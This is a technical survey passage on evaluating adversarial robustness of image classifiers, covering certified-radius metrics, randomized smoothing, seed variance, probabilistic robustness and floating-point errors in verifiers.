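The smallest radius in a small test set can overstate worst-case robustness, because the most fragile inputs may not be in the sample. Adding inputs can lower this minimum but never raise it. Suppose 1% of all possible inputs have a radius below 0.005. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 1,000 has a 0.004% chance.

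The lowest recorded radius can be unstable from one set of images to another. For one of Bosman and colleagues' networks, it was 0.001 on the training images and 0.011 on the test images. For another, it was 0.013 on the training images and 0.005 on the test images. Each network's mean radius differed by less than 10% between the same two sets.

### Why the mean hides fragile inputs

The mean radius is more stable because it combines all the inputs, but a few large radii can offset many small ones. Suppose one classifier has a radius of 0.5 at each of 100 inputs, and another has a radius of 5 at ten of those inputs and 0 at the other 90. Both have a mean radius of 0.5. If the certificates are exact, the certified accuracy at ε = 0.25 is 100% for the first classifier and 10% for the second. At ε = 1, it is 0% for the first and 10% for the second.

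The mean radius equals the area under the robust-accuracy curve, so it can't distinguish curves that enclose the same area. For example, if one curve stays at 100% up to a radius of 0.5, another stays at 10% up to a radius of 5, and both then drop to zero, each encloses an area of 0.5. Any average of radii over inputs has this weakness, including the class stability in Liu and Hansen's existence theorems.

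Something similar happened when Bosman and colleagues retrained the network with 2.9 million parameters. They trained one version with adversarial examples from a one-step attack of size 0.2 and another with examples from projected gradient descent of size 0.3. The table shows accuracies for the whole test set and mean radii for the first 100 test images.

| | Ordinary training | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
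|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 97.8% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.2 | 0.1% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.3 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 63.2% |
| Mean radius, correctly classified images | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.290 |
| Mean radius, misclassified images as 0 | 0.066 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Projected gradient descent gives the largest mean radius when the average excludes misclassified images. When the average includes those images with a radius of 0, the two adversarially trained networks have the same mean, although one is about 20 percentage points more accurate on clean images and the other is about 48 points more accurate under attack at 0.3.

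The small radii grew much less than the mean. With projected gradient descent, the mean for correctly classified images rose more than fourfold, while the smallest recorded radius among the test images rose from 0.003 to 0.007. Neither retrained network passed the log-normal test on the test images, so the log-normal shape isn't a general property of networks.

Giraudon and colleagues tried to make the mean radius less dependent on the choice of inputs. They divide each radius by −log(e^ℓ − 1), where ℓ is the classifier's loss at that input, so an easy input needs a larger radius to get the same ratio. In two-class logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the divisor equals the margin. The ratio is then the same at every correctly classified input, so it doesn't matter which of them are in the test set. But multiplying all the logits by ten makes the ratio ten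 times smaller without moving the decision boundary, so the measure reflects a network's confidence as well as its robustness.

### The average certified radius

Work on randomized smoothing has relied heavily on the average certified radius, which is the mean over a test set of the radius that smoothing certifies, with misclassified inputs counted as 0. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using this metric.

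Their proof uses a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the most common class in the dataset. Every input in that class therefore gets the largest radius that N samples can certify, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) for a failure probability of α. With K classes, at least 1/K of the inputs belong to the most common one. The average certified radius is therefore at least

(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

This grows without limit as N increases, although the classifier is wrong on every input from the other classes.

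The constant classifier's average certified radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples per image, it is 0.38. An ordinary smoothed CIFAR-10 network has an average of 0.534, which the constant classifier would need about 150 million samples per image to match. Raising σ increases its average faster, because noise never changes a constant label, but researchers normally compare methods at the same σ. The theorem therefore shows that a useless classifier can have a high average, but not that useless classifiers score higher than useful ones in practice.

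Sun and colleagues also show that the ranking can depend on the number of samples. They take two equally common classes and compare the constant classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input, with σ = 1 and α = 0.1%.

| Samples | Constant classifier | Correct on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

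With more than 200 samples, the constant classifier always has the higher average radius. With 100,000 samples, its average is 1.91, while the other classifier's average stays below Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Yet at a radius of 1, the constant classifier certifies half of the inputs and the other classifier certifies all of them.

### How the average favours easy images

The imbalance comes from the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the probability of the correct label under noise. The radius grows with pA at a rate of σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(pA)), where φ is the standard normal density. This rate is 2.5σ at pA = 0.5 and about 300σ at pA = 0.999. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, while raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

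Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a high average certified radius neglect hard images. They used the length of each image's gradient to measure how strongly it affects the network's weights during training. With plain training on noisy images, the gradients of easy images (pA above 0.5) were 0.45 times as long as those of hard images. With CAT-RS, the existing method with the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10, they were 4.28 times as long.

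They then designed a method to neglect hard images. Partway through training, it permanently discards images with a low pA. It also samples images with large certified radii more often and replaces random noise with adversarial noise of the same length. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
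|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Discarding hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

At σ = 1, the new method discarded 42% of the training images and still had the highest average certified radius, 0.844 against 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, its gain over training with plain noise was 85% to 97% of the best existing method's.

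Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, and at a radius of 1.5, CAT-RS certifies almost three times as many images as plain noise. But it correctly classifies fewer images, which the average alone would not show. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the network and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on the average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

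### What to report instead

For a fixed number of samples and failure probability, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. A reader who needs a radius of 0.5 can then compare methods at that radius, each using the σ that works best for it.

When the number of samples varies, they suggest reporting the distribution of pA over the test set, estimated from many samples. Anyone can then use it to calculate certified accuracies for fewer samples without running the network again. For example, with σ = 1, 100 samples and a failure probability of 1%, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a pA of at least 0.81. The network from the new method meets this requirement on 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so that is its expected certified accuracy.

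At a fixed σ, a higher pA always means a larger radius, so the distribution of pA contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve. But the distribution can't be used to compare different noise levels directly, because a pA of 0.9 corresponds to a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.

Sun and colleagues call one network better than another only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, at least as large a share of images has a pA above it. Often neither network is better by this definition. At σ = 0.5, their own network has the highest average certified radius but is the worst of those tested at thresholds below 0.75.

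### Ten training runs of the same network

Le and Cao trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the first 100 test images at each ε in ℓ∞, with a limit of five minutes per image. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points across the seeds, but the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. The best and worst seeds differed by 83 points in certified share.

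In a repeat of the experiment, the networks classified images of the surface of Mars by whether they contained frost. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.198 points.

| Images | ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
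| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Accuracy varied less than the radii across training runs partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars. This kept the accuracies close together, but training placed no similar constraint on the radii.

### The steep part of the curve

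The MNIST figures come from the steepest part of the robust-accuracy curve, where a small change in the radii moves many images across the threshold. The average certified share falls by 59 points between ε = 0.006 and 0.008. If the ten networks' curves have the same shape but are shifted slightly left or right, and both the radii and the shifts are normally distributed, shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.0009, or 12% of the typical radius, would produce the 28.9 points. They would also produce about 21 points at 0.006 and 23 at 0.008, close to the measured values.

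A 12% difference in radius between seeds looks much smaller than 28.9 points, but both describe the same networks. The standard deviation in points would be close to zero at an ε where almost every image or almost no image is certifiable. Le and Cao chose a range of ε over which the certified share falls from high to low, so their largest figure is near the maximum for these networks, not a typical value.

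Part of the difference may also come from the verifier, because some of the networks may have more proofs that exceed the five-minute limit.

### Ten seeds and 100 images

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the certified shares are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the MNIST standard deviation runs from about 20 to about 50 percentage points. Even the lower end is large, so the small number of seeds doesn't undermine the main result for MNIST.

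The Mars result is weaker. If 56% of images are certifiable on average, the random choice of 100 images can by itself give a standard deviation of up to 5 points between equally robust networks. Most of the Mars figures are only slightly higher than this. The exception is the 11.8 points at ε = 0.0009, but it is also the largest of the six values Le and Cao tested.

Le and Cao tested whether a seed that gives a high certified share on some images also does so on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' certified shares between the halves. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966 at every ε, so the differences between seeds were consistent across images. For Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. They conclude that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data. However, with ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence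 interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars data don't show whether this is true.

Le and Cao also warn against choosing the seed with the best certified share, because that tunes the seed on the test data. On MNIST, choosing a seed on one half of the images and measuring its certified share on the other half would have worked well. The chosen network's certificates are valid however the seed was chosen. A result from one lucky seed is misleading mainly as evidence about the training method, since another run of the same method may do much worse.

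### Seeds and published improvements

Le and Cao compared their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the standard deviations of 11.8 and 28.9. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are likely unconvincing.

The comparison doesn't establish this. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many of the 11 papers train networks specifically for certification, which may make their results more or less stable. Those 11 papers also report certified accuracy at other values of ε, where the curve may be much flatter.

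Sun and colleagues' smoothed networks are one such case. They trained their own method with three seeds at each noise level, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.44 points at any radius. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, it was 0.16 points. Certified accuracy varies so slowly with radius there that a 12% change in every radius would move it by only about one point. Three seeds are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, but an improvement of 5 points would be far outside this variation. Whether a published improvement is larger than the variation between seeds therefore depends on the training method and on ε, and researchers can find out only by repeating their own training runs.

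## Measures between the worst case and the average

An image can have an adversarial example very close to it even though the classifier gives it the same label under almost all random perturbations ten times as large. To measure probabilistic robustness, an evaluator chooses a distribution of perturbations and a tolerated failure rate, then looks for the largest perturbation size at which the label changes no more often than that rate. The rate applies to each input separately, whereas the guarantees of some fast smoothing methods hold only on average over inputs.

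### How the radius depends on the tolerated rate

If every perturbation has the same length and a uniformly random direction, the radius for a tolerated rate α is normally the typical radius T(x, α). This radius shrinks to the worst-case radius as α falls to 0. In the two-neuron network, the worst-case radius is 1, and the typical radius is already 1.0005 at α = 1%.

It happens extremely slowly in high dimension. The table gives the radius for a flat boundary and 3,072 input dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

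| Tolerated failure rate | Radius as a multiple of the worst-case radius |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43 |
| 0.1% | 18 |
| One in a million | 12 |
| One in a billion | 9 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 2 |

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes the same effect in terms of the distance a classifier must keep from the boundary. For noise of size ε in d input dimensions, that distance is ε if no failures are allowed, but only about (ε/√d)·Φ⁻¹(1 − α) if a failure rate α > 0 is allowed. With 3,072 dimensions and a failure rate of one in a million, the distance is about 9% of ε.

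### Counting failures in random samples

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to try random perturbations and count the failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. An evaluator who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which increases the total needed to about 4.7 million.

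Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.999% takes less than four times as many samples, whereas lowering the rate by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, but each sample requires a pass through the network. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 took 110 seconds to process 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph. At that speed, 3 million copies take 55 minutes, and the 3 billion needed for a rate of one in a billion take 38 days.

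To find a radius, the evaluator repeats the test at different noise sizes, usually with a binary search. This search is reliable only if larger noise causes more failures, which isn't always true. One exception is the two-neuron network from the section on randomized smoothing, which has a tiny disk of wrong labels near the input. The disk fills 0.8% of a ball of radius 0.11, but only 0.012% of a ball of radius 0.9. With a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the network fails the test at 0.11 and passes it at 0.9, so a search that starts at 0.9 misses the failure at 0.11.

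### PROVEN: a bound from the network's weights

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, bound the failure rate without sampling. They start from the linear function c·x + d that linear relaxation places below the margin inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Instead of requiring this function to stay positive everywhere in the ball, they limit how often random noise makes it negative. If the noise on each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ε in size, Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, gives

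failure rate ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε²‖c‖₂²) )

where μ is the value of the linear function at the unperturbed input. Weng and colleagues refer to the guaranteed share of perturbations as a confidence level, but the calculation involves no sampling error.

The linear function has to stay below the margin throughout the ball, so it gets lower as the ball grows, which reduces the gain over the worst-case certificate. If the function stayed the same for every ε, 784 equally weighted pixels and a tolerated failure rate of 0.01% would give a radius 6.5 times the worst-case certified radius. For the two-neuron network, the function is 2 − 2ε − x₁. With uniform noise and a tolerated rate of 10%, it certifies a radius of 0.71, only slightly more than the worst-case certificate of 0.67. The network's real failure rate doesn't reach 10% until the noise size is 1.22.

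The same thing limits PROVEN on trained networks. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the certified radius rose from 0.032 in the worst case to 0.056 at a tolerated rate of 0.01%. Raising the tolerated rate to 95% increased the radius only to 0.058. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the certified radius at a tolerated rate of 0.01% was 11% and 16% larger than in the worst case.

### Anderson and Sojoudi: optimisation over samples

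Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, avoid the linear relaxation. They look for the highest value r that the margin reaches with probability at least 1 − α. This is hard to solve directly, so they replace the probability with N random samples and require every sampled margin to be at least r. The solution is simply the lowest sampled margin. If it isn't negative, the failure rate is at most α with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

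N ≥ (2/α) · (ln(1/δ) + 1)

For α = 0.1% and δ = 0.001%, the formula requires 25,026 samples. The condition is the same as seeing no failures, and by direct calculation 11,508 samples would be enough.

They compared the methods on MNIST networks with uniform ℓ∞ noise. Each radius is an average over ten images.

| Hidden layers | Worst-case certificate | PROVEN, 0.1% | Samples, 0.1% | Samples, 25% | Samples, 50% |
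|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 neurons | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 0.541 | 0.620 |
| 2 of 1,024 neurons | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 0.855 | 0.932 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.880 |

The paper labels the worst-case column "minimum adversarial distortion", but the values are certified lower bounds. In a later version of the work, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi used mixed-integer programming to show that the exact worst-case radius for the smallest networks averaged about 0.07. For the network in the first row, the sampled radius at 0.1% is 13 times the certified radius but about five times the exact one, so much of the apparent gap between random and worst-case noise came from the loose certified bound.

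The sampled radii also have their own errors, some making them too large and others too small. Each test checks for only one randomly chosen wrong label, so noise that produces any of the other eight wrong labels doesn't count as a failure. The radius would be smaller if a change to any wrong label counted.

However, requiring no failures is very strict when the tolerated rate is high. At a tolerated rate of 25%, the method needs 101 samples without a failure. When Anderson and Sojoudi drew more than 48,000 new samples at the resulting radii, the failure rates were only 0.1% to 0.3%. A test that allowed failures would certify larger radii. For example, 1,000 samples with 180 failures would show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 25%.

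### ε-weakened robustness

*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines the failure rate at an input as the share of the surrounding ball's volume that adversarial examples fill. A classifier is ε-weakened robust at that input if this share is less than ε, so ε is a proportion here, not a distance.

They prove that deciding this exactly is PP-complete. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised algorithm is right more than half the time, though possibly only slightly more. It contains every problem in NP, so tolerating some failures doesn't make the exact question any easier than the worst-case one. They rewrite a logical formula as a network, as in the NP-completeness proof. With a tolerated share of one half, the question becomes whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula, rather than whether any does.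 The answer can depend on a single assignment out of 2¹⁰⁰, which no practical number of samples would reveal.

Sampling works well when the failure rate is clearly above or below the tolerated rate. Huang and colleagues use a statistical test meant to be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, but their formula mistakenly uses p(1 − p) instead of the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). At a tolerated rate of 1%, the formula gives a sample size of 891, and a network that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass about a third of the time. Their radii are therefore reasonable estimates but aren't guaranteed.

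On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the verifier ERAN usually certified a worst-case ℓ∞ radius of less than 2 brightness levels. At a tolerated rate of 0.1%, 70% of the images passed the sampling test at 18 levels. For the larger ResNet18, ERAN took 2,971 seconds on average and the sampling test took 3.3 seconds.

They also measured how the radius changed with the tolerated rate for one photograph of a car.

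| Tolerated rate | Radius, only "car" correct | Radius, "truck" also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 levels | 60 levels |
| 5% | 33 levels | 53 levels |
| 1% | 30 levels | 47 levels |
| 0.1% | 26 levels | 42 levels |

If the boundary were flat, the radius at 10% would be 2.4 times the radius at 0.1%. In the "car" column it is only 1.3 times as large, so the boundary isn't close to flat at these distances. Extrapolating from these rates to the worst case would be unreliable.

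Two other recent papers use similar quantities. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) argues that the "adversarial volume" around an image must be very small, since otherwise a few noisy copies of the image would reveal an adversarial example. Even a very small volume can lie very close to the image, however. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, uses the term "vulnerable mass" for the share of the data within a given distance of the boundary, which measures how many inputs are fragile rather than how many perturbations of one input are harmful.

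### Training for an intermediate goal

Training on noisy images minimises the average loss over perturbations, while adversarial training minimises the largest loss an attack can find. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), put both on one scale by using the q-norm of the loss:

( average of loss^q )^(1/q)

The q-norm of the loss over perturbations equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. If the loss is 1 for 0.1% of perturbations and 0 for the rest, the q-norm is 0.001 at q = 1, 0.50 at q = 10 and 0.93 at q = 100.

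*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) requires robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. Its method minimises the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction of perturbations. If that fraction is 1% and there are 1,000 noisy copies of an input, this is the average over the ten copies with the highest loss. The paper reports that the method balances ordinary and worst-case performance better than adversarial training does, with much less computation.

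*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and it also improved worst-case robustness. However, it lowered accuracy on clean images and increased the difference between training and test performance. The methods designed for probabilistic robustness kept more of the clean accuracy but gave much less protection against attacks. A hybrid method, AT-PR, trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples, since correcting that region should remove the largest volume of adversarial examples. It combined the advantages of both approaches but took longer to train.

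A theorem in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) is consistent with this result. A learner that minimises worst-case error on its training set achieves a probabilistically robust error close to the lowest worst-case error possible for its class of classifiers. The more training examples it has, the lower the tolerated failure rate can be.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a training method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They state the bound in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving

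failure rate ≤ (average loss under the noise) / (lowest loss at any misclassified point)

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the denominator can be as low as 0.69. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 0.1% would then require an average loss below 0.0007.

Maximising this bound is the same as minimising the average loss under noise, which ordinary noise training already does. The method differs in how it estimates that average. It draws examples that tend to have a high loss, then gives those with the highest loss the smallest weights. These weights fully correct for the biased sampling only with a very large number of examples, so adversarial examples keep some extra influence in the small batches used in training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report consistent improvements in probabilistic robustness, but the bound doesn't explain why their method should do better than training on noise.

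### Whether a low failure rate is enough

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that an adversary doesn't choose perturbations at random. A low failure rate also doesn't guarantee any minimum distance to the nearest error. In the two-neuron network with the extra disk, shrinking the disk while keeping its point nearest the input fixed can make the failure rate arbitrarily low, but an error remains only 0.09 away. The isoperimetric inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to an error, and only when that distance is measured from typical noisy copies of the input.

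For their smallest networks, Anderson and Sojoudi certified noise sizes above 0.1 at a tolerated rate of 0.1%, although the exact worst-case radius averaged about 0.07. They accept that such certificates "may completely fail in the presence of adversaries" and don't offer them as evidence of adversarial robustness.

They defend their approach by arguing that many hazards, such as measurement errors in a control system, involve no adversary. They also cite an international safety guide that aims for tolerable risk because absolute safety is impossible. An engineer who relied on the worst-case radius would reject a sensor with noise of 0.1, even though the noise would almost never cause an error. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, take a similar approach to medical records. They add Gaussian noise to the numerical entries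 and estimate an upper limit on the network's prediction error that holds with 95% probability.

This defence depends on choosing a realistic distribution. Huang and colleagues use the example of a raindrop on a camera lens to justify tolerating some failures. A raindrop changes many neighbouring pixels together, but the noise they test is independent from pixel to pixel. Anderson and Sojoudi suggest extending their method to a finite list of possible distributions. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown.

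The tolerable failure rate also depends on how often the classifier runs. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 2.6 million a day. If the noise is independent across images and the failure rate is one in a million per image, the classifier would make two or three errors a day on average.

Worst-case training also lowers accuracy, which is another argument for tolerating some failures. Robey and colleagues call adversarial training overly conservative, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) reports that models that do better on adversarial examples often have lower test accuracy. The PRBench comparison supports this argument, but it also weakens the case for targeted training, because adversarial training usually protected better against random noise too. The strongest reason to prefer a targeted method is therefore its higher accuracy on clean images, provided nobody is trying to attack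 the classifier.

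## What a certified radius tells an evaluator

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The classifier then gives the label "cat" to every input within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of that photograph, though the label may be wrong. Beyond a distance of 0.5, the label may change immediately or never, so another photograph of the same animal needs its own certificate unless it lies within 0.5 of the first. If the certificate comes from randomized smoothing, it applies to the base network's majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the base network itself, and has a small chance of being wrong.

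Most proofs also assume the classifier uses exact real arithmetic. The actual program rounds its results, so it computes a slightly different function, and the program that calculates the certificate usually rounds too.

### Rounding errors inside the certified radius

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Calculated from left to right, this equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1 in both. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order of the additions can depend on the processor, the software and the batch size.

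For a linear classifier, the formula for the radius is exact, so any label change inside the computed radius must come from rounding. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for such changes in random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs. For the largest classifiers, they found one about half the time when they also measured the perturbation's length in ordinary rounded arithmetic, and about 5% of the time when they used a guaranteed upper limit on that length.

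They then found adversarial examples for 9,671 test images on an ordinary MNIST network. For each image, they used a verifier based on mixed-integer programming to check whether the label could change within the distance of its adversarial example. The verifier wrongly certified that it could not for 1,531 images, or 16%. Each check used the exact distance of a known adversarial example, where an error in the last digits can reverse the answer, so the result doesn't mean that 16% of certificates at a typical ε are false.

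Rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers, so subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. They instead replace each number with a lower and an upper limit, always round the lower one down and the upper one up, and report the lower limit of the radius. With this change, their attack never succeeded on the random linear classifiers.

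For Lipschitz certificates, Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration. Unlike the power method, it approaches a matrix's spectral norm from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. They also note that LipNeXt uses reduced precision in training, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### Rounding at the radii people use

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), by Tobler and colleagues, describes a certifier whose code comes with a machine-checked proof. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so rounding errors come only from running the network itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether such certificates still hold despite those errors. False certificates existed at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸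 and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but at the standard ℓ2 radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit images found none for any test image.

The result was different when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancel the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors that the cancellation doesn't remove. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the attack found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 24 of them. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

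Szász and colleagues hid backdoors that depend on the computing environment. On a graphics processor, one of their networks classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the backdoors. An evaluator who trained the network can therefore worry much less about rounding than one who received the weights from a stranger.

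Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding in the network's arithmetic. It subtracts from the margin an upper bound on how much rounding can change the scores at any point in the ball, and it can tighten this bound with measurements from a 64-bit run. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of GPUPoly, a GPU version of the ERAN verifier. GPUPoly has a slightly easier task because it only has to certify an ℓ∞ ball that fits inside Murray's ℓ2 ball.

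| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more images than the other tool if rounding is ignored, but far fewer if it is included. Neither tool loses any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, so running the network in 64 bits avoids this loss where that is fast enough.

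### Wrong answers from verifiers

Some tools analyse the network's program code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. About a fifth of the answers given were therefore wrong, not 3% as Le and Cao report. These are general-purpose tools for C code, not neural network verifiers like α,β-CROWN, so neither figure is an error rate for published certified radii.

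Hardware caused a different problem in the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples changed the network's output as claimed on one machine but not on another, although the proofs did not change. The organisers therefore scored the main part of the competition twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The number of answers counted as wrong rose from 62 to 495, with 437 of the 495 from a single tool, SobolBox. The tolerance raised the count because it admitted more counterexamples, and each one counts against any tool that had proved the same property.

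When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, both may be right, because the counterexample may violate the property only when it is loosened by a small tolerance. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the counterexample's input to satisfy the original limits exactly and recalculated every output with one fixed software version. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer counts against another tool's proof.

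Under these rules, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer and 3,164 correct ones, while NeuralSAT gave 94 and 2,637. Five of the 13 tools gave no wrong or unsupported answers. A false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the real numbers could be higher.

### Certified inputs with the wrong label

A certificate can be proved correctly even when the label it certifies is wrong. For this and other reasons, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. Suppose a photograph of a cat lies 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, and an attacker moves it 1.3 straight across the boundary. The altered photograph is 0.8 past the boundary, so it has the wrong label and a larger certified radius than the original. A large radius is therefore not evidence that an input is genuine.

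Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certified radii knows where not to search, so only trusted people should have access to them. They also worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other protections. They even say that the only reliable information is the absence of a certificate, which is hard to accept because a missing certificate often reflects a loose bound, as it did for De Palma's adversarially trained networks.

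Certificates are more useful than this critique suggests if an attacker can move an input only a limited distance. Suppose the limit is ε and the classifier receives a photograph with a certified radius of at least ε. The original photograph lies inside the certified ball, so the attack can't have changed the label. If the classifier labels the original correctly, an attacker can get a certified wrong label only by moving the photograph farther than that label's certified radius. In the example, the attacker had to move the photograph 1.3 to get a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.8.

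Misclassified images also don't count toward certified accuracy. For inputs like those in the test set, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε, including attacks not yet invented. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change within the certified ball. They respond to the view that partial protection is still an improvement by arguing that people will mistake it for full protection. So the disagreement is mainly about whether real attackers are limited to ε and whether users know that the guarantee assumes this limit.

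### Changes that are large in norm

Often nothing limits the size of the change, because anyone who uploads a photograph can alter it as much as they like. Cullen and colleagues mention rotating or shifting an image, which standard norms are unlikely to cover. Even a nearly invisible change can be large in ℓ2. Raising every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by one level out of 255 moves it a distance of about 1.5. A certified radius of 1, which is large for ImageNet, doesn't cover this change.

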